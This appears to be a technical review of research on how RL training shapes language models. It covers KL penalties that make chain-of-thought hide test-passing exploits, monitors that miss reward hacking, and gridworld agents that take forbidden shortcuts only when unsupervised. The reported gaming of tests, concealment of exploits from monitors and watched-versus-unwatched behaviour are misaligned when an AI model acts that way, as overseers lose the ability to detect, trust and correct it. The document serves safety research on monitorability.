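In *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) trained open models on programming problems that the models could solve less than 2% of the time. In the instructions, they described three ways to pass the tests without solving the problem and asked the model not to use them. One was to end the program with a success code before any test could fail.

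The models earned reward for passing the tests, plus a small amount for putting their reasoning between the right markers. The content of the reasoning did not affect the reward. Honest work therefore earned almost nothing, and using the loopholes was never penalised. The enforcement condition predicts exploitation in this case, and the models did learn to exploit.

The UK AISI researchers trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. *DAPO* (2025) leaves out GRPO's KL penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. In some runs, the researchers put the penalty back with a weight of $\beta = 0.02$ and kept everything else the same. A language model then judged whether the reasoning matched the answer.

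UK AISI repeated the comparison on Olmo 3, a model with 32 billion parameters, using three random seeds. Reasoning was less faithful with the KL penalty every time, which is unlikely to be chance. With Qwen 2.5, also at 32 billion parameters, about 70% of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and nearly 100% with it, but this result comes from a single seed. Both results depend on the judge's verdicts, which UK AISI does not report checking against human labels.

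### How the penalty rewards each token

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so the logarithm in the KL divergence splits into a sum. If $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the reasoning and the answer together, the penalised objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R - \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}\right]$$

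A KL penalty gives the agent the same objective as adding a reward of $-\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for each token to the task reward $R$ it receives at the end. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gradients are also the same. At $\beta = 0.02$, a token that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference lowers the reward by 0.046, and one that is half as likely raises it by 0.014.

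The KL penalty treats the reasoning and the answer alike, so a developer can hide the reasoning from every grader and still reward it for resembling what the reference model would have written. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, warned that training can put indirect pressure on reasoning that nobody scores.

GRPO applies the penalty in a slightly different way, by adding an estimate of the divergence directly to the loss. *iGRPO* (2026) derives what each token then contributes to the gradient:

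$$\beta\,(w_t - 1)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}), \qquad w_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

This works like an extra advantage of $\beta(w_t - 1)$ for that token alone. A token that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference gets −0.018, and no token can get less than −0.02. Shah and colleagues point out that this is not the gradient of the penalty in the objective. The exact penalty also penalizes reasoning for an unusual answer that follows it, while GRPO's version penalizes only the answer's own tokens.

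This difference could matter a great deal for faithfulness. Suppose the reference model writes openly about using a loophole in 1% of its attempts and uses it in half of those attempts. In the other 99%, it uses the loophole once in 1,000 attempts. About 83% of the reference model's few exploits then come with open reasoning.

Under the exact penalty, the best policy keeps the share of open reasoning at 83% for any positive $\beta$. The task reward depends only on the answer, so the reweighting formula scales the probability of all reasoning that leads to the same answer by the same factor. Under GRPO's version, once the model exploits the loophole equally often after either kind of reasoning, the only remaining pressure on the reasoning is towards the reference model's overall mix of the two kinds, so the share of open reasoning falls towards 1%.

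In this simplified case, exploits become hidden because of how GRPO implements the penalty, and the objective itself doesn't favour hiding them. UK AISI did not compare the two versions, so this prediction still needs testing.

### When does the penalty outweigh the task reward?

UK AISI interprets its result with a framework from Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind. The framework splits the reward into one part that depends on the output and one that depends on the reasoning. The two parts are *in conflict* if reasoning that earns a high reasoning reward cannot describe the computation needed for a high output reward. Kaufmann and colleagues predict that training on conflicting rewards produces unfaithful reasoning. UK AISI adds that a KL penalty can create the conflict even if the developer never defines a reward for reasoning. Here the tests reward using a loophole, while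 the penalty favours text that resembles an honest attempt.

The outcome also depends on whether the model has to write about the loophole to use it. Suppose four of eight attempts pass the tests through a loophole and the other four fail. After GRPO's rescaling, every token in the successful attempts gets an advantage of +1 and every token in the failures gets −1. If only attempts that discuss the loophole succeed, this signal is at least 50 times as strong as the KL penalty, and the model learns to discuss the loophole.

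If the model succeeds equally often whether or not it discusses the exploit in its reasoning, the task reward favours neither kind of reasoning. The KL penalty of up to 0.02 per token is then the only consistent difference between them, and its effect can build up over hundreds of updates. This would explain how the penalty could have such a large effect at only 2 to 3% of the total loss. UK AISI also cites a finding by Vassoyan and colleagues (2025) that a share as low as 1% can bias a model and limit its exploration.

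Many loopholes may be simple enough to use without written reasoning. When the UK AISI researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini several sets of tasks with known exploits and did not let them reason first, the models could almost always find the exploits. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) find in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without a chain of thought as pretraining improves, so later models may manage harder exploits.

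### Other explanations for the missing reasoning

UK AISI considers three explanations besides suppression by the KL penalty. The first is that models start out with a strong habit of writing about honest problem-solving. This may partly explain the results for Qwen, whose reasoning was mostly unfaithful even without the penalty, perhaps because its developers had trained it on correct solutions to similar problems. It can't explain the Olmo results, because Olmo's reasoning stayed faithful without the penalty.

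A model could also memorise the loopholes, since the same three work on every problem, and then use them without needing to reason about them in writing. Again, Olmo learned the same loopholes without the penalty and did write about them. But memorisation and the penalty could still act together, with memorisation making the reasoning unnecessary and the penalty then removing it.

The researchers also consider whether the model works out the exploit without putting its reasoning into words. They would expect such a model to misbehave more in other settings than one that had only memorised the loopholes, but they did not see this. This is weak evidence against unspoken reasoning, because nobody knows how reliably such reasoning would affect behaviour in other settings.

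They favour suppression, in which the penalty makes the tokens that describe the exploit less likely. Consistent with this, divergence from the reference model was much smaller on the unfaithful model's reasoning tokens than on those of a model rewarded for faithful reasoning.

Exploitation can also escape reviewers when there is no KL penalty. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models without a KL penalty on rewards that contradicted the stated task. One task set a word limit but rewarded answers that exceeded it. Another rewarded favouring Gemini's answers over equally good ones from Claude, and a third rewarded code that passed only some of the tests. Across the tasks, the models exploited the reward in 87% of answers, compared with 5% for models trained on the correct reward. A monitor flagged only 18% of the exploits.

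Some models wrote up to three times the word limit while reasoning about how to stay within it. On the coding task, the reasoning sometimes shrank to a phrase such as "Output code", which gave the monitor nothing to check. A stronger monitor helped only slightly.

These results challenge UK AISI's assumption that reasoning stays faithful by default when no reward acts on it. The prompts may explain the difference. UK AISI described the loopholes in its instructions, so its models could mention them, while Yan and Hewitt did not reveal in their prompts what the reward favoured. Yan and Hewitt observe that models mostly reason about the contents of the prompt and still learn to maximise the reward. If so, a KL penalty would remove open reasoning only where it already exists, and training without the penalty would not create it.

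### Can developers keep the reasoning faithful?

Dropping the KL penalty is the simplest remedy, but the reasoning may then gradually become unreadable. The UK AISI researchers tested two alternatives.

The first, applying the penalty only to the final answer, roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning. The remaining half suggests either that suppression is not the whole explanation or that pressure on the answer also affects the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways that penalising bad outputs can affect the reasoning. First, a model trained to write harmless-looking answers may start to write harmless-looking reasoning too. Second, since each token depends on the ones before it, harmless-looking reasoning may make a harmless-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both.

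The second was to reward faithfulness directly. A successful exploit earned a reward of 4, and the researchers subtracted 0.5 if the judge found the reasoning unfaithful. The reasoning became almost completely faithful, but the model kept exploiting, as expected, since an openly described exploit still earned 4 and an honest failure earned nothing. The same judge supplied the training signal and measured the outcome, which makes the improvement in faithfulness less certain. A model could learn to write what the judge accepts without becoming easier for other monitors to read, and the researchers say they don't know whether training on faithfulness has such side effects.

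Yan and Hewitt try to help the model say truthfully what its reward favours. A language model compares answers that earned high and low rewards during a first training run and writes a description of what the reward seems to favour. The developer then trains the original model again, with this description in half of the prompts. The monitor caught 85% of exploits, up from 18%, while the rate of exploitation fell only from 87% to 79%. The method also caused false alarms about models trained on the correct reward, mostly on the answer-comparison task.

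Lost monitorability may also be recoverable after training. Anwar and Bakker (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a stage that maximises the mutual information between reasoning and answer, which measures how much the reasoning reveals about the answer. This stage restored most or all of the lost monitorability in three models whose reasoning had been deliberately degraded. The paper's examples of what degrades reasoning include training against a monitor and compressing the text, but not KL penalties, so the stage's effect on UK AISI's models is unknown.

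### Open reasoning and misbehaviour elsewhere

Faithful reasoning may come with more misalignment elsewhere. When UK AISI tested its trained models for misaligned behaviour outside the coding problems, those that had reasoned openly about the loopholes had about three times the misalignment rate of those that had not. This was true both of models trained without a KL penalty and of models trained with the penalty and a reward for faithfulness, so the absence of the penalty can't be the whole reason.

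The researchers suggest that a model that repeatedly writes out a plan to break its instructions learns something more general than a model that uses a loophole by reflex. If so, a developer who makes exploitation easier to see may also make it more likely to spread. Another possible explanation is that models with unfaithful reasoning also hide misbehaviour better in the tests, to the extent that the tests rely on what the models write. Hidden exploitation is still unsafe under either explanation, because the exploits continue and the monitor misses them.

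### Could this happen in frontier training?

Three loopholes that work on every problem are much easier to memorise than the varied flaws of real training tasks. But Anthropic had found the same three in its own production environments, so they aren't purely artificial. The larger unknown is whether leading laboratories use a KL penalty, since the developers of the leading closed models don't publish this detail. UK AISI notes that DeepSeek and Kimi models have used one or something close to it, while Lambert describes newer open recipes that have dropped it.

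Other parts of training can affect the reasoning in the same way. UK AISI names per-token entropy terms and on-policy distillation, which trains a model to match another model's probabilities on text the first model wrote. It argues that developers who claim not to train on the chain of thought should also disclose these indirect pressures.

Even direct training pressure on a model's reasoning can go unnoticed. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of episodes. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish indicators for five conditions that monitoring depends on. These indicators could reveal a loss of monitorability even when its cause is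 unclear.

Developers could look for this effect in their own training records. UK AISI suggests searching for models that first reason about an exploit, then stop mentioning it but keep using it. A monitor that counted only mentions would record this change as a fall in exploitation.

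## How do exploration noise and entropy schedules change the distance an agent keeps?

An agent that acts partly at random will sometimes cross a threshold where the penalty jumps, even when it aims to stay below it. If the agent is penalized for these accidents during training, it learns to aim further below the threshold. The more random its actions are, the larger this margin is, so an entropy schedule that reduces the randomness also brings the agent closer to the threshold.

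### The margin a noisy agent keeps

Let an agent choose the size of an action and earn a reward equal to that size, minus a fine of $F = 10$ whenever the action exceeds a limit. It draws its actions from a bell curve with spread $\sigma$ and a mean that lies a margin $m$ below the limit. Suppose also that it cannot set its mean more than 5 above the limit. Otherwise it could aim 20 above, pay the fine every time and still come out ahead. Measured from the limit, the expected reward is

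$$J(m) = -m - F\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where the $\Phi$ term is the chance of an accident. Moving the mean up by one small unit earns one unit of reward and adds $(F/\sigma)\,\varphi(m/\sigma)$ in expected fines, where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve. The best margin is where the two are equal:

$$\frac{F}{\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right) = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = \sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac{F}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}}$$

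| Noise σ | Best margin | Share of actions fined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.66 | 4.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.33% |
| 0.01 | 0.035 | 0.03% |

The limit and the fine are the same in every row, so the margin comes from the noise. As the noise goes to zero, the agent settles at the limit. For the driver with a fine of 1.0, the same formula gives a resting speed of 89.8 km/h when the spread in its speed is 5 km/h, and 97.3 km/h when the spread is 1 km/h.

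The size of the fine matters much less, because it appears inside a logarithm. At σ = 0.1, raising the fine from 10 to 1,000 widens the margin from 0.27 to 0.41, while raising σ to 1 with the fine still at 10 widens it to 1.66. The margin peaks at about 2.4, when σ is also about 2.4, and then shrinks as noise increases. Above σ = 4 there is no resting point below the limit, because the agent's actions are so scattered that aiming lower hardly changes how often it is fined.

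### The margin under an entropy bonus

Most policies learn their spread as well as their mean. In this example the reward favours the smallest possible spread, since accidents reduce reward and randomness adds none. An entropy bonus favours a wider spread. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that if a bell-curve policy has separate parameters for mean and spread, the bonus acts directly only on the spread. The fine then makes the mean adjust to the wider spread.

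The entropy of a bell curve is $\ln\sigma$ plus a constant, so a bonus of weight $\tau$ adds $\tau\ln\sigma$ to the objective. Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma$ to zero gives

$$F\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)\frac{m}{\sigma} = \tau$$

Substituting the earlier condition, $F\varphi(m/\sigma) = \sigma$, gives $m = \tau$, so the margin equals the weight of the bonus. If a schedule lowers the weight steadily from 1 to 0 and training keeps up, the agent's mean moves steadily from 1 below the limit to the limit itself. With a weight above about 2.4, the spread never stops growing.

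*Safe Score Matching* (2026) proves for a safe reinforcement learning method that the policy concentrates on the best permitted actions as the *temperature*, another name for the entropy weight, goes to zero. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that a minimum temperature leaves a lasting bias. Near a penalty cliff, such a bias keeps the agent some distance from the edge, so developers may prefer to keep it even though they usually see it as a drawback.

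### Cliff walking

Cliff walking, a standard textbook example, shows the effect in a grid with 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and must reach the bottom right. The ten squares between them are the cliff. Each step earns −1, except that a step into the cliff earns −100 and returns the agent to the start. The route along the cliff's edge takes 13 steps, and a route through the top row takes 17.

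Two learning rules, Sarsa and Q-learning, produce different routes. Both estimate the return $Q(s,a)$ from taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and both explore by choosing a random action with probability $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the best-looking action otherwise. After a step that earns reward $r$ and leads to situation $s'$, each rule moves its estimate towards a target:

$$\text{Sarsa: } r + Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Q-learning: } r + \max_{a} Q(s', a)$$

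$a'$ is the action the agent takes next, including any random one, so Sarsa's estimates include the penalty for random falls. One random move in four goes down, so each step beside the cliff carries a 2.5% chance of a fall. Over ten squares, about 22% of crossings include a fall, which lowers the return by more than 20 points on average. The detour through the top row lowers it by only 4, so Sarsa learns to stay well away from the edge.

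Q-learning estimates values as if the next action will be the best one. Its estimates therefore don't account for slips, and it learns the route along the edge, which is best only for an agent that never slips. Because the agent does slip during training, it earns less per episode than Sarsa.

The difference disappears as exploration goes to zero. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, falls from the edge route lose the agent about 2.7 points per crossing, still slightly more than the 2 points it would lose to the extra steps needed to walk one row higher. Below roughly 0.75%, the edge is the better route for Sarsa too, so a schedule that lowers $\varepsilon$ far enough removes the extra distance Sarsa keeps from the edge.

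The textbook section *On-Policy Learning* gives a numerical example of the same switch. Going up from the starting square leads to a place where random moves are very dangerous, while going right avoids it. The learned values are:

| Learning rule | Going right | Going up | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa, 20% exploration | 9.27 | 7.90 | right |
| Sarsa, 10% exploration | 13.04 | 13.95 | up |
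| Q-learning | 19.48 | 23.28 | up |

Halving the exploration rate reverses Sarsa's choice, even with the same rewards. The textbook recommends Sarsa for agents that will keep exploring after deployment and suggests that Q-learning may suit those that won't. Whether an agent uses Sarsa or Q-learning also affects what it learns when people interrupt it.

### What happens when the noise changes after training?

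The bell-curve agent shows what can go wrong if the noise in deployment differs from the noise in training. Each row below is an agent with the best margin for its training noise, and the last three columns give the share of its actions that exceed the limit at each level of deployment noise:

| Training noise | Margin | Deployed at σ = 1 | Deployed at σ = 0.1 | Deployed at σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
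| 1 | 1.66 | 4.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 39% | 0.33% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.035 | 49% | 36% | 0.03% |

Of the three agents, the one trained with almost no noise looks the safest in its training log, where only 0.03% of its actions are penalized. But it breaks the limit on 36% of actions when deployed with noise of 0.1. The extra noise could come from a worn motor or, for a language model, a higher sampling temperature.

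If the developer freezes the policy before lowering the noise, the agent keeps its margin and stops having accidents. If training continues at the lower noise, the agent moves closer to the edge. Its violation rate also falls, from 4.8% to 0.03% in the example, so a developer who tracks only violations would see steady improvement while the margin shrinks by a factor of almost 50. A safety test on an early checkpoint would also overstate the distance the finished agent keeps.

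Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study agents that train with noise and run without it. Their algorithm, C-PG, maximises return subject to limits on expected total cost. They prove that, under certain assumptions, switching off the noise at the end of training leaves the best deterministic policy that respects those limits. One assumption is a smooth objective, which a penalty cliff can violate once there is no noise to blur it. They also note that training against a slightly stricter limit can eliminate violations. The developer chooses this margin, and it remains after the noise is switched off.

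Common test procedures can hide this kind of risk. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) penalizes simulated robots during training for every moment they spend above a speed threshold, which creates a penalty cliff. During evaluation, the PPO agent takes its mean action instead of sampling. The researchers add a fixed amount of outside noise to every action in both training and evaluation, which makes the test more realistic. But the results are still weak evidence about how an agent would behave if it kept sampling its actions in deployment.

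### Entropy collapse

A developer can schedule when the noise falls, but without a schedule a policy often loses its randomness much earlier, which researchers call *entropy collapse*. Training raises the probability of an already common action more than that of an equally good rare one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the agent can keep reinforcing early choices even when better actions exist.

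Language models trained with GRPO often undergo entropy collapse. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect to individual tokens: tokens whose updates lower entropy consistently outweigh tokens whose updates raise it. The paper's remedy rescales the two groups to balance them. According to the review in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026), collapse makes a model's answers less diverse, which leaves less gradient to learn from and lowers final performance.

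With low entropy, an agent may settle on behavior near an oversight boundary before it has found a safe alternative. Suppose the agent learns early to stop just short of a review threshold, and an honest approach that would earn more starts with a probability of 1%. A batch of 1,000 attempts contains about ten examples of the honest approach. If entropy collapse cuts the probability to one in a million, the agent will see about one example every 1,000 batches. Low entropy can also protect against exploitation when the rare action is an exploit the agent hasn't yet discovered.

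*Yahtzee* (2026) trains agents to play the dice game and uses an entropy schedule meant to prevent this. The game has many stable but inferior strategies, such as always trying for five of a kind. The entropy bonus stays constant at the start of training, then falls linearly until near the end. Choices about which dice to roll tended to collapse early, so they have their own entropy bonus, separate from the one for scoring choices.

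For language models, a suitable weight is harder to find. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a single entropy bonus for the whole model had no stable setting. Entropy still collapsed when the bonus was too small, and when it was too large, the model in effect exploited it, learning that uncertainty was rewarded and producing incoherent text.

*Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) explains that long answers make the problem worse because a bonus raises the probability of many tokens that were close to impossible. If each token has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, about 90% of 100-token answers avoid an error, but fewer than 1% of 5,000-token answers do. *STARE* (2026) finds that raising the sampling temperature only delays the collapse.

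*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a controller that adjusts the weight during training, since a fixed weight cannot adapt to changes in the policy's entropy. In the bell-curve example, a controller that held the spread constant would also hold the margin constant. Total entropy is less informative for language models. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) argues that the location of the uncertainty is what matters, because entropy can fall when a model drops its mistakes or when it loses valuable solutions. A model could vary its wording widely and still use the same loophole every time.

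### The cliff of overcommitment

The size of each update also affects how quickly entropy falls. *The Cliff of Overcommitment with Policy Gradient Step Sizes* (Jordan, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) trained agents in a small two-dimensional world with two goals. The nearer goal gave a reward of 1 and the farther one 10, and each step subtracted 0.01. The study tried 800 random step sizes and allowed each run up to 100,000 episodes to find a near-optimal policy.

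With step sizes below the best value, the simpler agents usually succeeded, though slowly. Above it, training time rose steeply and many runs never succeeded. The "cliff" in the title is this steep drop in performance as the developer changes a training setting. It is not a penalty cliff, because the world contains no fine or reviewer. It also differs from the cliffs in parameter space that Sullivan and colleagues mapped.

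Jordan and colleagues considered whether the large updates had overshot good policies. Returns sometimes dropped sharply, but this also happened in successful runs, and agents could recover if their entropy stayed high. The failed runs had low entropy and stayed on a plateau. PPO showed the same cliff in the two-goal world. On a simulated four-legged robot, PPO's action noise also shrank as the step size rose above the best value, until very large steps appeared to make training diverge. Low entropy doesn't explain every failure, since some neural-network agents failed even with small steps.

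The study gives a reason to doubt that trust regions can prevent an agent from settling too early. These methods aim to ensure that an update doesn't lower the return. An update that takes an agent from wandering at random to committing fully to the nearer goal meets that condition, but the agent then stops exploring. An update that commits the agent to a mediocre exploit would also meet it.

### Does entropy make an agent robust or imprecise?

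Maximum entropy reinforcement learning makes entropy part of the agent's goal throughout training. Its best-known algorithm is soft actor-critic (SAC). Researchers disagree about whether this approach helps agents avoid serious mistakes.

*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves that maximum entropy RL protects against some changes in the rewards and the environment. In the proof, an adversary makes changes up to a set limit, and the limit an agent can withstand grows with the policy's entropy. In one test, a robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal, then had to do it with an obstacle in the way. The standard agent had learned a single route and almost always hit the obstacle. The maximum entropy agent had learned many routes, and some of them still worked.

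In another of their tests, laid out much like cliff walking, an agent crosses a plane that contains heavily penalized regions. The maximum entropy agent acted almost without randomness near these regions and more randomly once it was past them. A standard agent with ordinary noise added after training could get around a new obstacle, but it also strayed into the penalized regions. Noise that an agent has trained with can therefore be much safer than noise added later.

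The guarantee is weaker for a sudden penalty that the agent never saw in training. In the theorem about changed rewards, the adversary's budget limits

$$\log \int \exp\big(r(a) - \tilde r(a)\big)\, da$$

where $r$ is the training reward and $\tilde r$ the changed one. If possible actions run from 0 to 1, a new fine of 1 on 1% of them gives a value of 0.017. A fine of 10 on the same actions gives 5.4, over 300 times as much. A new penalty cliff can thus easily fall outside the changes that the theorem covers. Eysenbach and Levine also stress that an agent needs a fairly large entropy weight to be robust.

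Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, show how a large entropy weight can reduce performance when a task requires precise actions. In their toy example, an agent first chooses between two situations. In the good one, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 give a reward of 1, and any other action between −1 and 1 gives −20. In the bad one, every action gives −1. An agent that maximizes only reward picks the good situation and acts precisely.

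With an entropy weight $\alpha$, the value of a situation also depends on how many acceptable actions it offers. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Zhang and colleagues use, the two values are approximately

$$V_{\text{good}} = 0.99 + \alpha\ln 0.2, \qquad V_{\text{bad}} = -0.99 + \alpha\ln 2$$

At their weight of $\alpha = 1$, these are −0.62 and −0.30, so the agent prefers the situation where it always loses. The preference would reverse at weights below about 0.86. When they trained both algorithms on this example, SAC chose the bad situation and PPO chose the good one. More training would not help SAC, because its choice is optimal for its objective.

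They also prove that any task with continuous actions can be given extra situations that make the maximum entropy optimum as bad as the worst possible policy, while leaving the ordinary optimum unchanged. The proof relies on tasks modified for this purpose, and their experiments address how often the problem occurs in other tasks. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot, but better on three other tasks. In one of those, SAC found a way around a wall that trapped PPO.

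SAC and PPO differ in much more than entropy, so that comparison cannot isolate the effect of entropy. A second experiment comes closer to doing so. Zhang and colleagues modified SAC to ignore the entropy term wherever it distorted the values of actions too much, and this corrected most of the mistakes in the vehicle and quadrotor tasks.

The two papers are compatible because Eysenbach and Levine mainly test what happens when conditions change after training, while Zhang and colleagues test performance under the training conditions. For an agent near an oversight boundary, the effect of entropy depends largely on how many actions the rules allow. If most actions are safe and a few bring a large penalty, entropy encourages the agent to keep its distance from the penalized actions. If only a narrow range of actions complies with the rules, entropy can steer the agent away from compliance altogether.

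### Studies of violations and reward hacking

Few studies vary entropy and measure violations directly. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026), agents explore a grid with unsafe tiles in the centre. An agent trained only to maximise entropy entered the unsafe tiles, while one trained with an added penalty avoided them. This fits the derivation above, in which noise makes an agent keep its distance only because accidental crossings are penalised. If crossing a review threshold carries no penalty, or the monitor misses the violation, extra randomness gives the agent no reason to keep its distance and may help it discover the gap in oversight.

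The evidence on reward hacking is weaker. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three KL weights, then continued with reinforcement learning against learned reward models. As the KL weight increased, their measure of reward hacking rose from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8. They argue that a higher weight lowers the policy's entropy, which leaves it fewer ways to improve without reward hacking.

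Their own measurements barely support this explanation. The three starting models had almost the same entropy, between 0.81 and 0.82, and the one with the highest KL weight gained a little entropy during reinforcement learning. Their proof sketch also counts against it, since it implies that entropy rises with the KL weight. With only three models, a perfect ordering would occur by chance one time in six.

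*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tests a measure of the model's token entropy as the reward. The models learned to exploit it, and in the basic set-up their answers grew to the maximum length. With a KL penalty, they collapsed into very short answers, with no gain in final accuracy. Every change of temperature also led to short answers, and more PPO updates on each batch made the collapse into long answers much faster. These settings changed the form and speed of the exploitation but did not stop it.

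## Does the starting policy decide what the agent settles on?

An agent that learns from its own attempts can reinforce only behaviour it sometimes produces. A warm start determines which behaviours those are and how common each one is. It can decide which of two strategies the agent settles on if both earn the same reward, but if one earns more, a start that favours the lower-reward strategy usually just delays the higher-reward one.

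### How a head start grows

*Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* (2026), by the AI alignment research group Geodesic, works through both cases for a single decision with a softmax policy. The push towards an action is its probability times its advantage, so the more common of two equally good actions gets the larger push and its lead widens.

Suppose an agent fails on 90% of attempts, succeeds honestly on 6% and succeeds through a gap in oversight on 4%, and both kinds of success earn a reward of 1. If exact policy gradient runs until only 1% of attempts fail, the agent is honest on about 91.5% of attempts and uses the gap on 7.5%. If the two starting shares are swapped, it uses the gap on about 91.5%. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that the ratio between two equally rewarded options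 always keeps moving in favour of the one that started ahead. When the two start equal, Geodesic's simulations show that chance in the first few batches can decide which one the agent settles on.

Geodesic also considers an agent that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly but can exploit all of them, so that honesty earns 0.8 on average and the exploit earns 1. Once outright failures have become rare, let $p$ be the share of exploits and $\Delta$ the difference in reward, here 0.2. The softmax gradient then gives

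$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 2\,\Delta\,p\,(1-p)$$

With a step size of 1, this takes the following number of updates:

| Share of exploits at the start | Updates until half of attempts are exploits |
|---|---|
| 10% | 33 |
| 1% | 270 |
| 0.1% | 2,500 |
| 0.01% | 25,000 |

Making the exploit ten times rarer delays it about tenfold. With the same reward, an agent trained for 1,000 updates would end up exploiting from the 1% start but look honest from the 0.1% start. Real training is less predictable because it estimates the gradient from samples. In Geodesic's sampled runs, some starts that were safe under the exact gradient still led to the exploit when the agent happened to try it early.

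Barzdukas and colleagues demonstrated the selection effect in a language model. They first trained the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to imitate example answers, a method called *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), so that it answered as "Alice" half the time and as "Bob" the other half. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the opposite. The questions differ only in their labels. After reinforcement learning on A questions alone, the model answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B, even though nothing in training had discouraged it from answering B.

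If the labels were "reviewed" and "unreviewed", the same process could select an agent's unreviewed conduct without ever rewarding it. Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built in the two personalities, so their experiment shows that such selection can happen, but not how often it does.

### Language models in small grid worlds

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) looked for such effects in models without planted behaviours. They turned the AI Safety Gridworlds into text and used GRPO to train Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The prompt showed the grid and listed the four possible moves, but did not mention the goal, the rewards or any rule.

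In Absent Supervisor, where the agent can take a forbidden shortcut, the trained 7-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10 in two of three runs, and the third run stalled. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. In the two smaller models, hidden reward stayed near zero, far below observed reward.

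Boat Race rewards the agent for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designers want it to complete laps. The models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero.

Island Navigation has no gap between observed and hidden reward, but the smaller models still learned useless behavior. The agent loses a point with each step, and walking into the water ends the episode. If three attempts in a group of four wander for 50 steps and the fourth walks into the water after 3, GRPO gives the fourth an advantage of +1.73, so training reinforces it. One 14-billion-parameter run learned to reach the goal and scored about 45, but the others did not reach it reliably.

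The untrained Qwen models showed no comparable gap between observed and hidden reward, but this is weaker evidence against a tendency to exploit than it seems. In Absent Supervisor they scored around −50 or lower, and an agent that wanders for all 50 steps scores −50. A model that never reaches the goal can't benefit from a shortcut to it. More capable models took the shortcut without any training on the grids. GPT-5-mini, for example, averaged 28 in observed reward and 13 in hidden reward.

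In Island Navigation, the untrained models scored −2 to −8, which suggests that their episodes ended within a few steps, probably in the water. If so, training reinforced behavior the models already had.

### Is the failure structural or a case of lock-in?

Çağatan and Zhao call reward hacking "a structural consequence of optimizing proxy objectives with capable models". They also attribute it to lock-in, where the model is competent enough to find a rewarding strategy immediately and so never explores far enough to find the safe one. If the failure is structural, it should appear whatever the starting policy, but if it is lock-in, a different starting policy should avoid it.

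For Absent Supervisor, we can compare the scores with those of three simple strategies, using the values given earlier and a supervisor who is present in half of all episodes:

| | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the shortcut | 32 | 17 |
| Take the detour only when supervised | 44 | 29 |
| Always take the detour | 41 | 41 |
| Trained model, 7 billion parameters | about 25 | about 10 |
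| Trained model, 14 billion parameters | about 40 | about 25 |

The smaller model's scores are consistent with lock-in, because they fit an agent that always tries the shortcut but sometimes fails to complete it. The larger model's average hidden reward of 25 doesn't fit that pattern. Shortcuts never earn more than 17, so this model took the detour in roughly a third of episodes. Both of its scores match an agent that always takes the shortcut when unsupervised and takes the detour in about two thirds of supervised episodes.

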